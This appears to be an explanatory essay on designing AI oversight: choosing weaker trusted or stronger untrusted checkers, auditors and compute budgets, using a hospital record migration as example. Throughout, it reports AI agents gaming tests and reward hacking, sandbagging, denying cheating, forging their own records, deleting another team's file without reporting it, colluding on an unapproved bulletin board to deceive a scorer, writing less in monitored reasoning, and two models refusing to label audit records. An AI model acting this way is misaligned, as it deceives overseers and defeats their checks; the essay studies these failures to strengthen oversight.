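OpenAI also used an older model for at least one measurement. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.4 Thinking read Astra's chain of thought for signs that Astra was considering how people would grade or monitor it. The essay argues that a low count may only mean that Astra doesn't write such thoughts down. On one cybersecurity test, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing about a tenth as much, which suggests that more of its reasoning is unwritten. A stronger checker wouldn't solve this, because it would read the same incomplete text.

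### Are weaker models more trustworthy?

A weaker model is easier to trust in one respect, because it is less able to plan and carry out a deception unnoticed. It may still behave badly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, calculated as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

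The table combines figures from the tracker with others reported by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

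GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest models available, are among those that cheated least, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a light model from an older generation, cheated most, so weaker models do not appear to be generally better behaved. The figures also don't show that capability makes models honest. GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper than Astra and cheated about as rarely. Claude's rate fell from 14.1 to 4.1 percent between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but that may be due more to changes in training than to added ability. The smaller differences could also be chance, since the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

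In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was harder to monitor. A model can therefore behave better than its predecessor while giving its developers less evidence of how it behaves, and whether a model counts as trusted depends on that evidence.

### What a cheating rate leaves out

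An agent can cheat in these tests without intending to deceive. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, according to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The agent might have been hiding what it did, or it might not have considered the other team. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid, whatever its reason.

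*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. For a checker, the failure to admit cheating is more worrying than the cheating itself, because a checker's job is to give an honest account of what happened.

The cheating rate also depends heavily on instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity problems. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent without a warning to 8.5 percent with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, although four models cheated more when told not to. A paragraph of instructions is very unlikely to have changed the models' underlying honesty.

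A model planning a serious deception would have good reason not to cheat on small things. We would expect a low cheating rate from an honest model, but also from a dishonest one that suspected it was being tested.

Cheating may still be a warning sign. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such a model is likely to cause trouble when the stakes are higher. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A high rate of cheating is therefore a good reason to keep a model away from important checks, though a low rate is only weak evidence that the model will report what it finds. In an exchange quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an OpenAI employee agreed with a critic that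 low rates of cheating don't amount to alignment, but maintained that Astra was in a real sense more aligned than Sol.

A developer should ask exactly what a model is trusted to do. Gemini 3.8 Flash may well be too weak to keep up an elaborate deception, and a hospital could trust it in that sense. But its cheating rate is 62.8 percent, so it might test only the first hundred records and then report that it had tested the migration on a copy of the database.

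### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Honest checkers can miss the same flaws. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of flaws. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of flaws get past both. But if the second checker misses 60 percent of the flaws the first missed, 6 percent get past both.

A weaker second checker can be the better choice here. If it misses 30 percent of all flaws, but its misses are independent of the first checker's, only 3 percent get past both. That is half as many as get past the first checker and the strong second one together, even though the weaker checker alone misses three times as many flaws as the strong one.

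Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how much models' mistakes overlap. They start from an existing measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often that would happen by chance, given each model's accuracy. In the example, both checkers catch 86 percent of the flaws and both miss 6 percent, so c_obs is 92 percent. Each checker catches 90 percent on its own, so by chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. That makes κ about 0.56, where 0 means the misses are independent and 1 means they always coincide. For two equally accurate checkers, κ is the same as the correlation in Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula.

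Goel and colleagues refine the measure so that two models that give different wrong answers no longer count as agreeing. The new measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every possible answer, not just its top choice.

They applied it to 130 open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after allowing for chance. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Hossain and colleagues found the same tendency among more recent frontier judges. If the pattern holds for today's models, a second frontier checker from another company will add less protection than its accuracy suggests.

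Choosing a smaller model doesn't guarantee independence either. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues paired small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with larger ones of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. The small models, trained for the tasks, were right about 79 percent of the time. The larger models, after training on the correct answers, were right about 86 percent of the time. At least one model in each pair was right about 89 percent of the time. So the small models were right on only about a fifth of the questions the larger ones got wrong, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on nearly four-fifths.

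A developer should therefore test a second checker on the flaws that the first one missed. The second checker's overall miss rate is a poor guide to how many of those flaws it will catch.

### Favouring its own work

A checker may also be too generous to its own work. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models serving as judges favoured their own answers. This bias matters because models' work still often falls short of what an employer would accept, and a biased checker might approve it. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models its regular staff tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it expects of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra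 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the employee standard.

Using a different model as the checker may not remove the preference, because Goel and colleagues found that it extends to similar models. They had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51 percent correct compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

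Part of the 0.84 correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more similar to good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. This counts against the weaker checker, particularly if it comes from the proposer's own family. However, a correlation can't establish that similarity causes the generous marks. One simple explanation is that a judge that shares a model's mistaken belief will mark the mistake as correct, even if it doesn't favour that model.

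### Cheating learned from teammates

Models can go wrong together because they share training, or because one agent copies what it sees others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied copying in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by making the program return the wrong answer the test expected.

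Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Four percent cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94 percent when it contained a cheat that the system had accepted. The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

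In one experiment, Vaid also used gpt-5.6-luna as a checker. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though the same model copied accepted cheats almost every time as a worker. This is some of the best evidence for using an untrusted model as a checker, since its behavior in one role evidently doesn't determine its behavior in another. However, the cheats were easy to recognize, and the checker had no reason to hide them. Vaid also didn't test whether checkers become more lenient after seeing other checkers approve cheats.

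Even this excellent checker didn't stop the cheating. After seeing the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 of the 172 workers also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Vaid suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

A warning from an honest teammate kept cheating down to 20 percent when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, but 82 percent cheated despite the same warning when the record showed that the system had accepted it. A checker that examines work only after the system has accepted it may therefore be too late to influence the other agents.

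Cheating could carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, not much above the baseline. This suggests starting each check with a fresh copy of the checker that sees the proposal and the evidence but not the history of other agents' accepted cheats.

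All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and the results may not carry over to ordinary software work. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code project and ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, which fits what Vaid saw with Claude, but it never removed the cheat either. This was an informal test by one developer, and the agent was there to write code, not to review it. Still, the result suggests that an agent that doesn't cheat won't necessarily act on cheating by others.

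Keeping agents apart can also be difficult. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. If the proposer and the checker are copies of one model and can reach each other, the developer can't assume they will work separately.

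### Choosing one, or using both

The weaker trusted model is the better choice when the check is simple enough for it. Comparing old and new records for 60 patients takes little ability, so the hospital gains almost nothing from a stronger model and may as well use the one it has more reason to trust. The case for the trusted model is also stronger when the only more capable checker is a copy of the proposer, or when a single concealed flaw would do enormous harm.

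When a plan is long and its flaws are subtle, the weaker model may approve nearly everything, so its honesty is of little use. The stronger model is the better choice if honest mistakes are the main worry, the judge can verify its objections, and tests have shown that it catches flaws the weaker model misses.

A developer who can run two checkers can use both models. In the example from the start of this section, the weaker model finds 50 percent of flaws and the stronger one finds 90 percent. If the stronger model hides everything it finds, the judge still learns of 50 percent of the flaws from the weaker one. If the stronger model is honest, the judge learns of at least 90 percent, and 95 percent if the two models' misses are independent.

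The main drawback of using both checkers, apart from the price, is more false rejections. If each checker objects to 10 percent of sound plans and one objection is enough to block a plan, together they block up to 20 percent. The judge can reduce this by examining each objection on its merits and not just counting votes. The weaker checker should also finish before it sees the stronger one's opinion. Otherwise it may rely on that opinion and stop checking for itself, as gpt-oss-20B seems to have done in Elasky and colleagues' debates.

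The judge should treat the stronger model's objections and approvals differently. If the model says a patient's allergy has disappeared from the records, the head of IT can confirm this in a minute, whatever the model's motives. If it says the plan is safe, she can't confirm that with a quick lookup. She shouldn't let that approval overrule an objection from the weaker model until someone has checked the records.

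## What should the third team do, and how strong should it be?

When the critic objects to a plan, the head of IT may lack the time or knowledge to decide whether the objection is right. A third team can check objections for her, audit the plans the critic approves, or coach the proposer before it starts work.

| Job | What the third team must see | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit plans that the critic has passed | The plan, the underlying data and a record of how the proposer worked | Find flaws that the critic missed |
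| Coach the proposer | The task and a history of similar failures | Predict where such plans go wrong |
| Check the critic's objections | The plan, the objection and the evidence behind it | Tell a real flaw from an invented one |

At the hospital, an auditor would have to find the free-text allergies after a capable critic had missed them. A coach only needs to give a general warning about free text. An objection checker has the easiest job, because the critic gives it a patient's name and it looks up one record. Christiano wanted his team C to be better equipped than the other two, which makes the most sense for auditing.

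### Critics that invent flaws

Someone has to check objections because critics make some of them up. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize computer code. OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind they rated highly.

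CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also reported far more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training.

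When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting some of its comments, the results were about as thorough as the model's own critiques and contained fewer invented bugs. These people would have missed many of the real bugs by themselves, but they could still reject some of the false objections. A third team that checks objections can apparently be weaker than the critic.

### A model that grades objections

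Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, gave this job to a model. Their system, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes mathematical proofs. A generator acts as proposer, a verifier as critic and a "meta-verifier" as third team. Training went as follows:

1. The verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). Human experts have scored the same proof. If their score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns 1 − |s′ − s|.
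2. That reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the flaw it names doesn't exist. So experts also grade the verifier's reports, asking whether the flaws are real and whether they justify the score. The meta-verifier learns to give the same grades.
3. The verifier trains again, with its reward now multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade. The right score for an imaginary reason earns little or nothing.
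4. The generator trains to write proofs that the verifier scores highly.
5. As the generator improves, its mistakes get harder to find. The verifier therefore examines each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every flaw reported. If enough reports with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw survives, it gets a 1. Experts decide the unclear cases, or the developers discard them. The results become training data for the next verifier.

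By the last two rounds, step 5 had replaced human labelling entirely.

Training with the meta-verifier raised the average grade of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. Its reasons for those scores improved, which matters to anyone who has to repair the plan. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the meta-verifier gave the grades and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it.

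Shao and colleagues report that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. They didn't need a stronger model for the third role. They first trained a separate meta-verifier to check the flaws, then taught the verifier to both find and check them. The finished system, which used a single model to write and check proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90.

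### Auditing what the critic has passed

An auditor starts without an objection to check, so it may have to read a long record of an agent's work and decide whether anything in it is wrong. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built the MALT collection to test how well models do this. It holds 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them by hand. Some records show reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating, or sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does worse than it could.

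*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests with two models from the original study (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught 98 percent of the reward hacking, so a stronger auditor could catch very little more.

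In one of the easier cases, OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and all the auditors recognized this as cheating. The edit was visible in the record, whereas an agent that sandbags may produce work that merely looks mediocre. METR found that auditors needed to see an agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but seeing it made little difference for reward hacking. If the hospital's proposer had noticed the free-text allergies and decided to ignore them, no auditor, however capable, could distinguish this from an honest oversight with only the finished plan.

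The 80 percent figure for sandbagging probably overstates the auditors' ability. METR produced these cases by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model remove any mention of the instruction from its reasoning. METR warns that these cases are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler sabotage.

Hall and Thompson also tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to label the records. Different instructions would probably have worked, but the researchers kept METR's wording to make the results comparable. A developer who plans to give the audit to the strongest model should first check that the model will perform it.

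### Eighteen real flaws and 49 false alarms

Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate can produce more false findings than real ones. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 plans that the critic has passed, and 20 of them are flawed. The auditor catches 90 percent of the flawed plans and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. It reports 18 real flaws and 49 false ones, so only 27 percent of its alarms are real.

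This happens because the critic has already removed most of the flawed plans, leaving few for the auditor to find. If 200 of 1,000 plans had been flawed, the same auditor would have raised 180 real alarms and 40 false ones. A better critic therefore makes each of the auditor's alarms less likely to be real. The flaws that the critic misses are also the hardest to find, so 90 percent detection is optimistic.

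OpenTools reports a similar imbalance from Hall and Thompson's work, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and nearly perfect detection, that ratio would arise if about 3 percent of the records contained misbehaviour.

A developer who can afford a more capable auditor could use the extra ability to catch more flaws or to raise fewer false alarms. In the example with 20 flawed plans, the choices look like this:

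| Auditor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Flawed plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| Perfect detection, 5% false alarms | 20 | 49 | 29% | 0 |
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 18 | 10 | 64% | 2 |

If the head of IT can examine every alarm, perfect detection catches two flawed plans that would otherwise be missed, while fewer false alarms spare her 39 examinations. When patients could die, she should prefer catching the two flawed plans.

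But suppose she has time for only 30 alarms and picks them at random. With the original auditor, she finds about 8 flawed plans. With perfect detection, she finds 9. With the auditor that raises fewer false alarms, she can examine all 28 alarms and finds 18. So extra capability should go into precision, meaning the share of alarms that are real, until the judge can examine every alarm. After that it should go into detection. It also helps if the auditor can rank its alarms by how likely they are to be real, since the judge can start at the top.

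A checker of objections can also improve precision. If it keeps 95 percent of the real alarms and throws out 80 percent of the false ones, the head of IT receives about 17 real alarms and 10 false ones. That is almost as good as the more precise auditor, and the checker has to examine only 67 alarms instead of 1,000 plans. The head of IT can then make the auditor more suspicious without receiving too many false alarms to handle.

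Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't seem good enough for tasks that require catching nearly every case.

### An investigation that relied on AI analysts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what happens when people cannot examine all the evidence themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

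GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis, often by directing large groups of other agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced over a thousand pages of reports, which the investigators struggled to check. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". He wrote that the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as the agents they were studying. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

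The analysts made several kinds of error:

- One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- An early search for deception missed the fact that some agents had forged small parts of their own records. When the investigators later asked specifically about tampering, the analysts found at least 96 transcripts with successful forgeries.
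- The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the account, it concluded that the first may have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the act.

METR also couldn't rule out that its analysts had lied. It noticed no lies, but it wasn't confident that it would have.

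The investigators read selected passages themselves and devised tests with answers they could check. To find out whether they had all the relevant transcripts, they picked some of the agents' messages at random and had an analyst look for the source of each. An early test showed that the first collection was badly incomplete. OpenAI repeated that test with a larger sample, got a similar result and supplied more transcripts. When the investigators tested the final collection with 100 messages, the analyst found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. OpenAI also provided the true times of 20 actions, and the investigators' estimates were within a few minutes of them.

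These tests showed that the evidence was nearly complete and the timeline roughly right. They couldn't show whether an analyst had described another agent's motives fairly, which is where METR suspected bias. METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but no human team could have reviewed the material in the time available.

A small experiment suggests that auditors drift towards the views of those they audit because they hear the reasons behind the decisions. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes 150 cases in which one model made a decision without quite enough evidence and another audited it. When the first model couldn't respond to the auditor, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 decisions. When the first model could explain itself, the auditor switched from suspicion to approval without new evidence in 12 percent of cases,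 or 4 percent if the auditor was told to stay independent. The comparison is a little shaky, because a true rate of 12 percent would still produce no wrong approvals in 25 cases about 4 percent of the time.

One remedy in the essay is to let an auditor withdraw an objection only if the proposer supplies the missing evidence or the auditor explains why it no longer needs that evidence. The essay concedes that this may be too strict, since a good argument can legitimately change what known facts seem to show. The strict rule is clearly right for the free-text allergies. The proposer should have to show that the allergies are in the new system, not just explain why they probably are.

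### Coaching, mutual review and a safety lead

A proposer may need outside help even when it can fix its own mistakes. Shao and colleagues found that their generator, when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. But it could repair those flaws if it received the verifier's report. For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs, paired the best ones with reports on their flaws and had the generator write improved versions. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a maximum of 16 times.

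This is coaching on a draft. A coach can also give advice before anyone starts work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared such advice with several forms of review. They gave the same software tasks to single agents and to teams of nine Claude agents, each with one manager and eight programmers.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

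Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did, and more capable models didn't reliably make better teams. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

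Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They assigned each programmer a reviewer, had the programmers review one another, or had the manager review everyone. They tested each arrangement with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions worked reliably, and neither did a group chat.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. A lead alone gave uneven results on some models. The most reliable arrangement added a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Across the models, the lead alone raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an unaided team. The document alone raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32.

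The lead seems to have helped by making someone responsible for the whole program. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the complete program, and less likely to fix a problem when they found one. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 76 percent of the lead's benefit, but only 6 percent of the document's. The document apparently made each programmer more cautious without making anyone look harder for problems. This explanation fit the news task less well.

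The safety lead ran on the same model as its teammates, so its advantage was authority, not capability. If a hospital moves its patient records to a new system and has one checker review the translation of drug codes and another review the record counts, both may approve their part while nobody checks whether the allergies were transferred. Upgrading both checkers wouldn't help much if each still looked only at its own part.

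All the agents were Claude models. Because the tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, the study shows how to make a team give more weight to safety, but not that a safety lead would find more flaws in a plan where the two goals don't conflict.

### If the proposer is rewarded for passing

In Christiano's design, the proposer neither gains nor loses from what the auditor finds. Rewarding plans that pass the audit can backfire, even though those plans ought to be better. In Gans and Holden's economic model (*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, 2026), stronger auditing leads agents that it fails to deter to hide their violations better. Rare, random audits can deter every type of agent, but only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents can't learn in advance which cases the auditor will examine.

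The third team would do each of its jobs less well. An auditor's approval would be weaker evidence that a plan is sound, because the proposer would learn which flaws that auditor tends to miss. Coaching would help the proposer pass the audit without improving its plan. After a warning about free text, for example, the hospital's proposer might add a line saying that staff will review the free-text fields, which satisfies the auditor even if no staff have time to do it. A checker of objections would face plans whose real flaws are hard to confirm, because the proposer gains whenever the checker dismisses an objection. Such a flaw might appear only when three unusual settings coincide.

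DeepSeek did reward its generator for passing the verifier, and a proposer does need some such reward to improve. But it also rewarded the generator for admitting flaws. The generator had to review its own proof, and its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-review)

A generator that wrote a worthless proof earned 0.24 if it accurately described what was wrong with it, and nothing if it called the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-review earned the maximum score of 1. Gans and Holden likewise suggest giving agents credit for stopping when they could gain from a violation and erase the evidence.

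As a separate test, DeepSeek's developers also had human experts mark the final contest proofs, and they kept those marks out of the generator's reward. A developer can likewise train the proposer against the critic and keep the auditor's findings out of the proposer's reward. Using those findings to improve the critic is safer than using them to reward the proposer, but a critic trained on them will gradually teach the proposer what the auditor looks for.

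The auditor's reward also matters. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors wrote less reliable reports when the firms they inspected chose and paid them. Rewarding auditors for raising alarms causes the opposite problem. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained auditors to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. When they rewarded an auditor for how worrying its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They got better results by having a judge compare two audits of the same model and reward the better one. They also had to include models with no hidden behaviour, because otherwise the auditors raised too many false alarms.

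### How much strength each job needs

Training a model for its specific task can make up for much of what it lacks in general ability. After Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to audit, it matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure of auditing and scored higher on audit quality (72.7 versus 68.0). McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without CriticGPT's special training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs. Neither result shows that a small auditor could find what a frontier critic has missed in a long plan, but both suggest trying a specially trained model before paying for a larger one.

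A third team that checks the critic's objections can be weaker than the critic if the objections point to something it can look up. It needs more ability when it has to follow a long argument behind an objection. If the third team coaches, knowledge of past failures matters more than ability, and a good file of failed migrations might help a modest model more than upgrading the model would.

The auditor should have priority for the best model, but the critic may already be using it. A second copy would share the critic's blind spots, so the developer should then give the auditor evidence that the critic lacked, such as the results of a trial migration. With that evidence, even a mid-sized model could find the missing allergies after the strongest model had approved the plan.

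## How should a fixed amount of compute be divided?

Proposals, criticisms and audits all use compute, and a developer has a fixed amount for each task. Suppose the hospital has enough compute to write 195 migration plans. The proposer could write all 195 and leave nothing for checking, or write a few and leave most of the compute to the checkers.

More plans make it likelier that at least one is sound, and more checking makes it likelier that someone recognises the sound one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product:

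P(success) = P(a correct proposal exists) × P(the checker selects it, given that it exists)

The chance that at least one attempt is right can be much higher than the chance of selecting a right one. When a small Llama model tried each of a set of competition mathematics problems many times, at least one attempt was right on 98 percent of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only about 43 percent.

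### Choosing among proposals

Taking the most common answer is called majority voting, and it needs no checker. In best-of-n selection, a checker scores each of n proposals and the developer takes the one with the highest score. Weighted voting combines the two by adding up the scores of all the proposals that give the same answer. The three methods can disagree, as in this example with six proposals:

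| Answer | Proposals giving it | Checker's scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.6, 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting picks 12, best-of-n picks 18 and weighted voting picks 15.

Voting works only if different proposals can give the same answer. Two forty-page migration plans never match, so the hospital would need a checker however small its compute budget. Most of the experiments below use questions with short answers, where voting is a strong alternative to checking and uses little compute. Their results therefore understate the value of checking plans.

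Checkers also come in two kinds. A scoring checker (researchers say "discriminative") reads the proposal and outputs a number. A reasoning checker ("generative") writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. A developer can run a reasoning checker several times on one proposal and average the verdicts. Scoring takes much less compute, because a model can read a text far faster than it can write one.

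### When reasoning checkers overtake voting

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared reasoning checkers with majority voting at equal compute. If each of S proposals gets V checks, and a check takes λ times as many tokens as a proposal, the total cost is

C = S(1 + λV)

where writing one proposal costs 1. For their trained checker, λ was 2. A budget of 195 then pays for 195 unchecked proposals, 65 proposals with one check each, or 3 proposals with 32 checks each.

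Singhi and colleagues used the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to write solutions and, after extra training, to check them. With 32 checks per solution, checking needed a quarter as many solutions as voting to do equally well, but eight times as much compute in total. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so beyond that point only checking benefited from more compute. Even then, improving on voting's best result by 3.8 percent took 128 times the compute.

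Checking helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement reached 30 percent. On a harder contest, it almost doubled voting's success rate, using 256 times the compute. Checking also needed less compute to catch up with voting when the model was better. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, checking matched voting at four times the compute and beat it by 2.5 percent at sixteen times.

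Singhi and colleagues also found that as the compute budget C grows, the best number of proposals rises as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per proposal as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best division has about 3.7 times as many proposals, each checked about 2.5 times as often.

Most of the compute can still go to checking, because every new proposal also has to be checked. At one of the budgets tested, eight checks per proposal worked better than four. With λ at 2, the eight checks used 16 units of compute for every unit used to write the proposal, so checking took 94 percent of the total.

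### Why more proposals stop helping

Iyengar's formula explains why voting or a weak checker does well at first and then stalls. Suppose each proposal for a given problem is right with probability p. The checker accepts right proposals with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the developer submits an accepted proposal at random. The checker accepts a share s = tp + f(1 − p) of all proposals, and the chance of submitting a right one from N proposals is

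(tp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one proposal, which approaches 1 as N grows. The other part is the share of accepted proposals that are right. It doesn't depend on N, so it sets a ceiling that more proposals can't raise.

The table gives the chance of success if 20 percent of proposals are right and the checker accepts 90 percent of those.

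| Proposals | Checker accepts 10% of wrong proposals | Checker accepts 5% of wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 66% | 75% |
| 20 | 69% | 81% |

With the first checker, going from 10 proposals to 20 adds 3 points, while keeping 10 proposals and halving the false acceptance rate adds 9. In the formula, a wrong submission and no submission are equally bad. At the hospital a wrong submission is much worse, so the hospital should start putting compute into the checker sooner than the table suggests.

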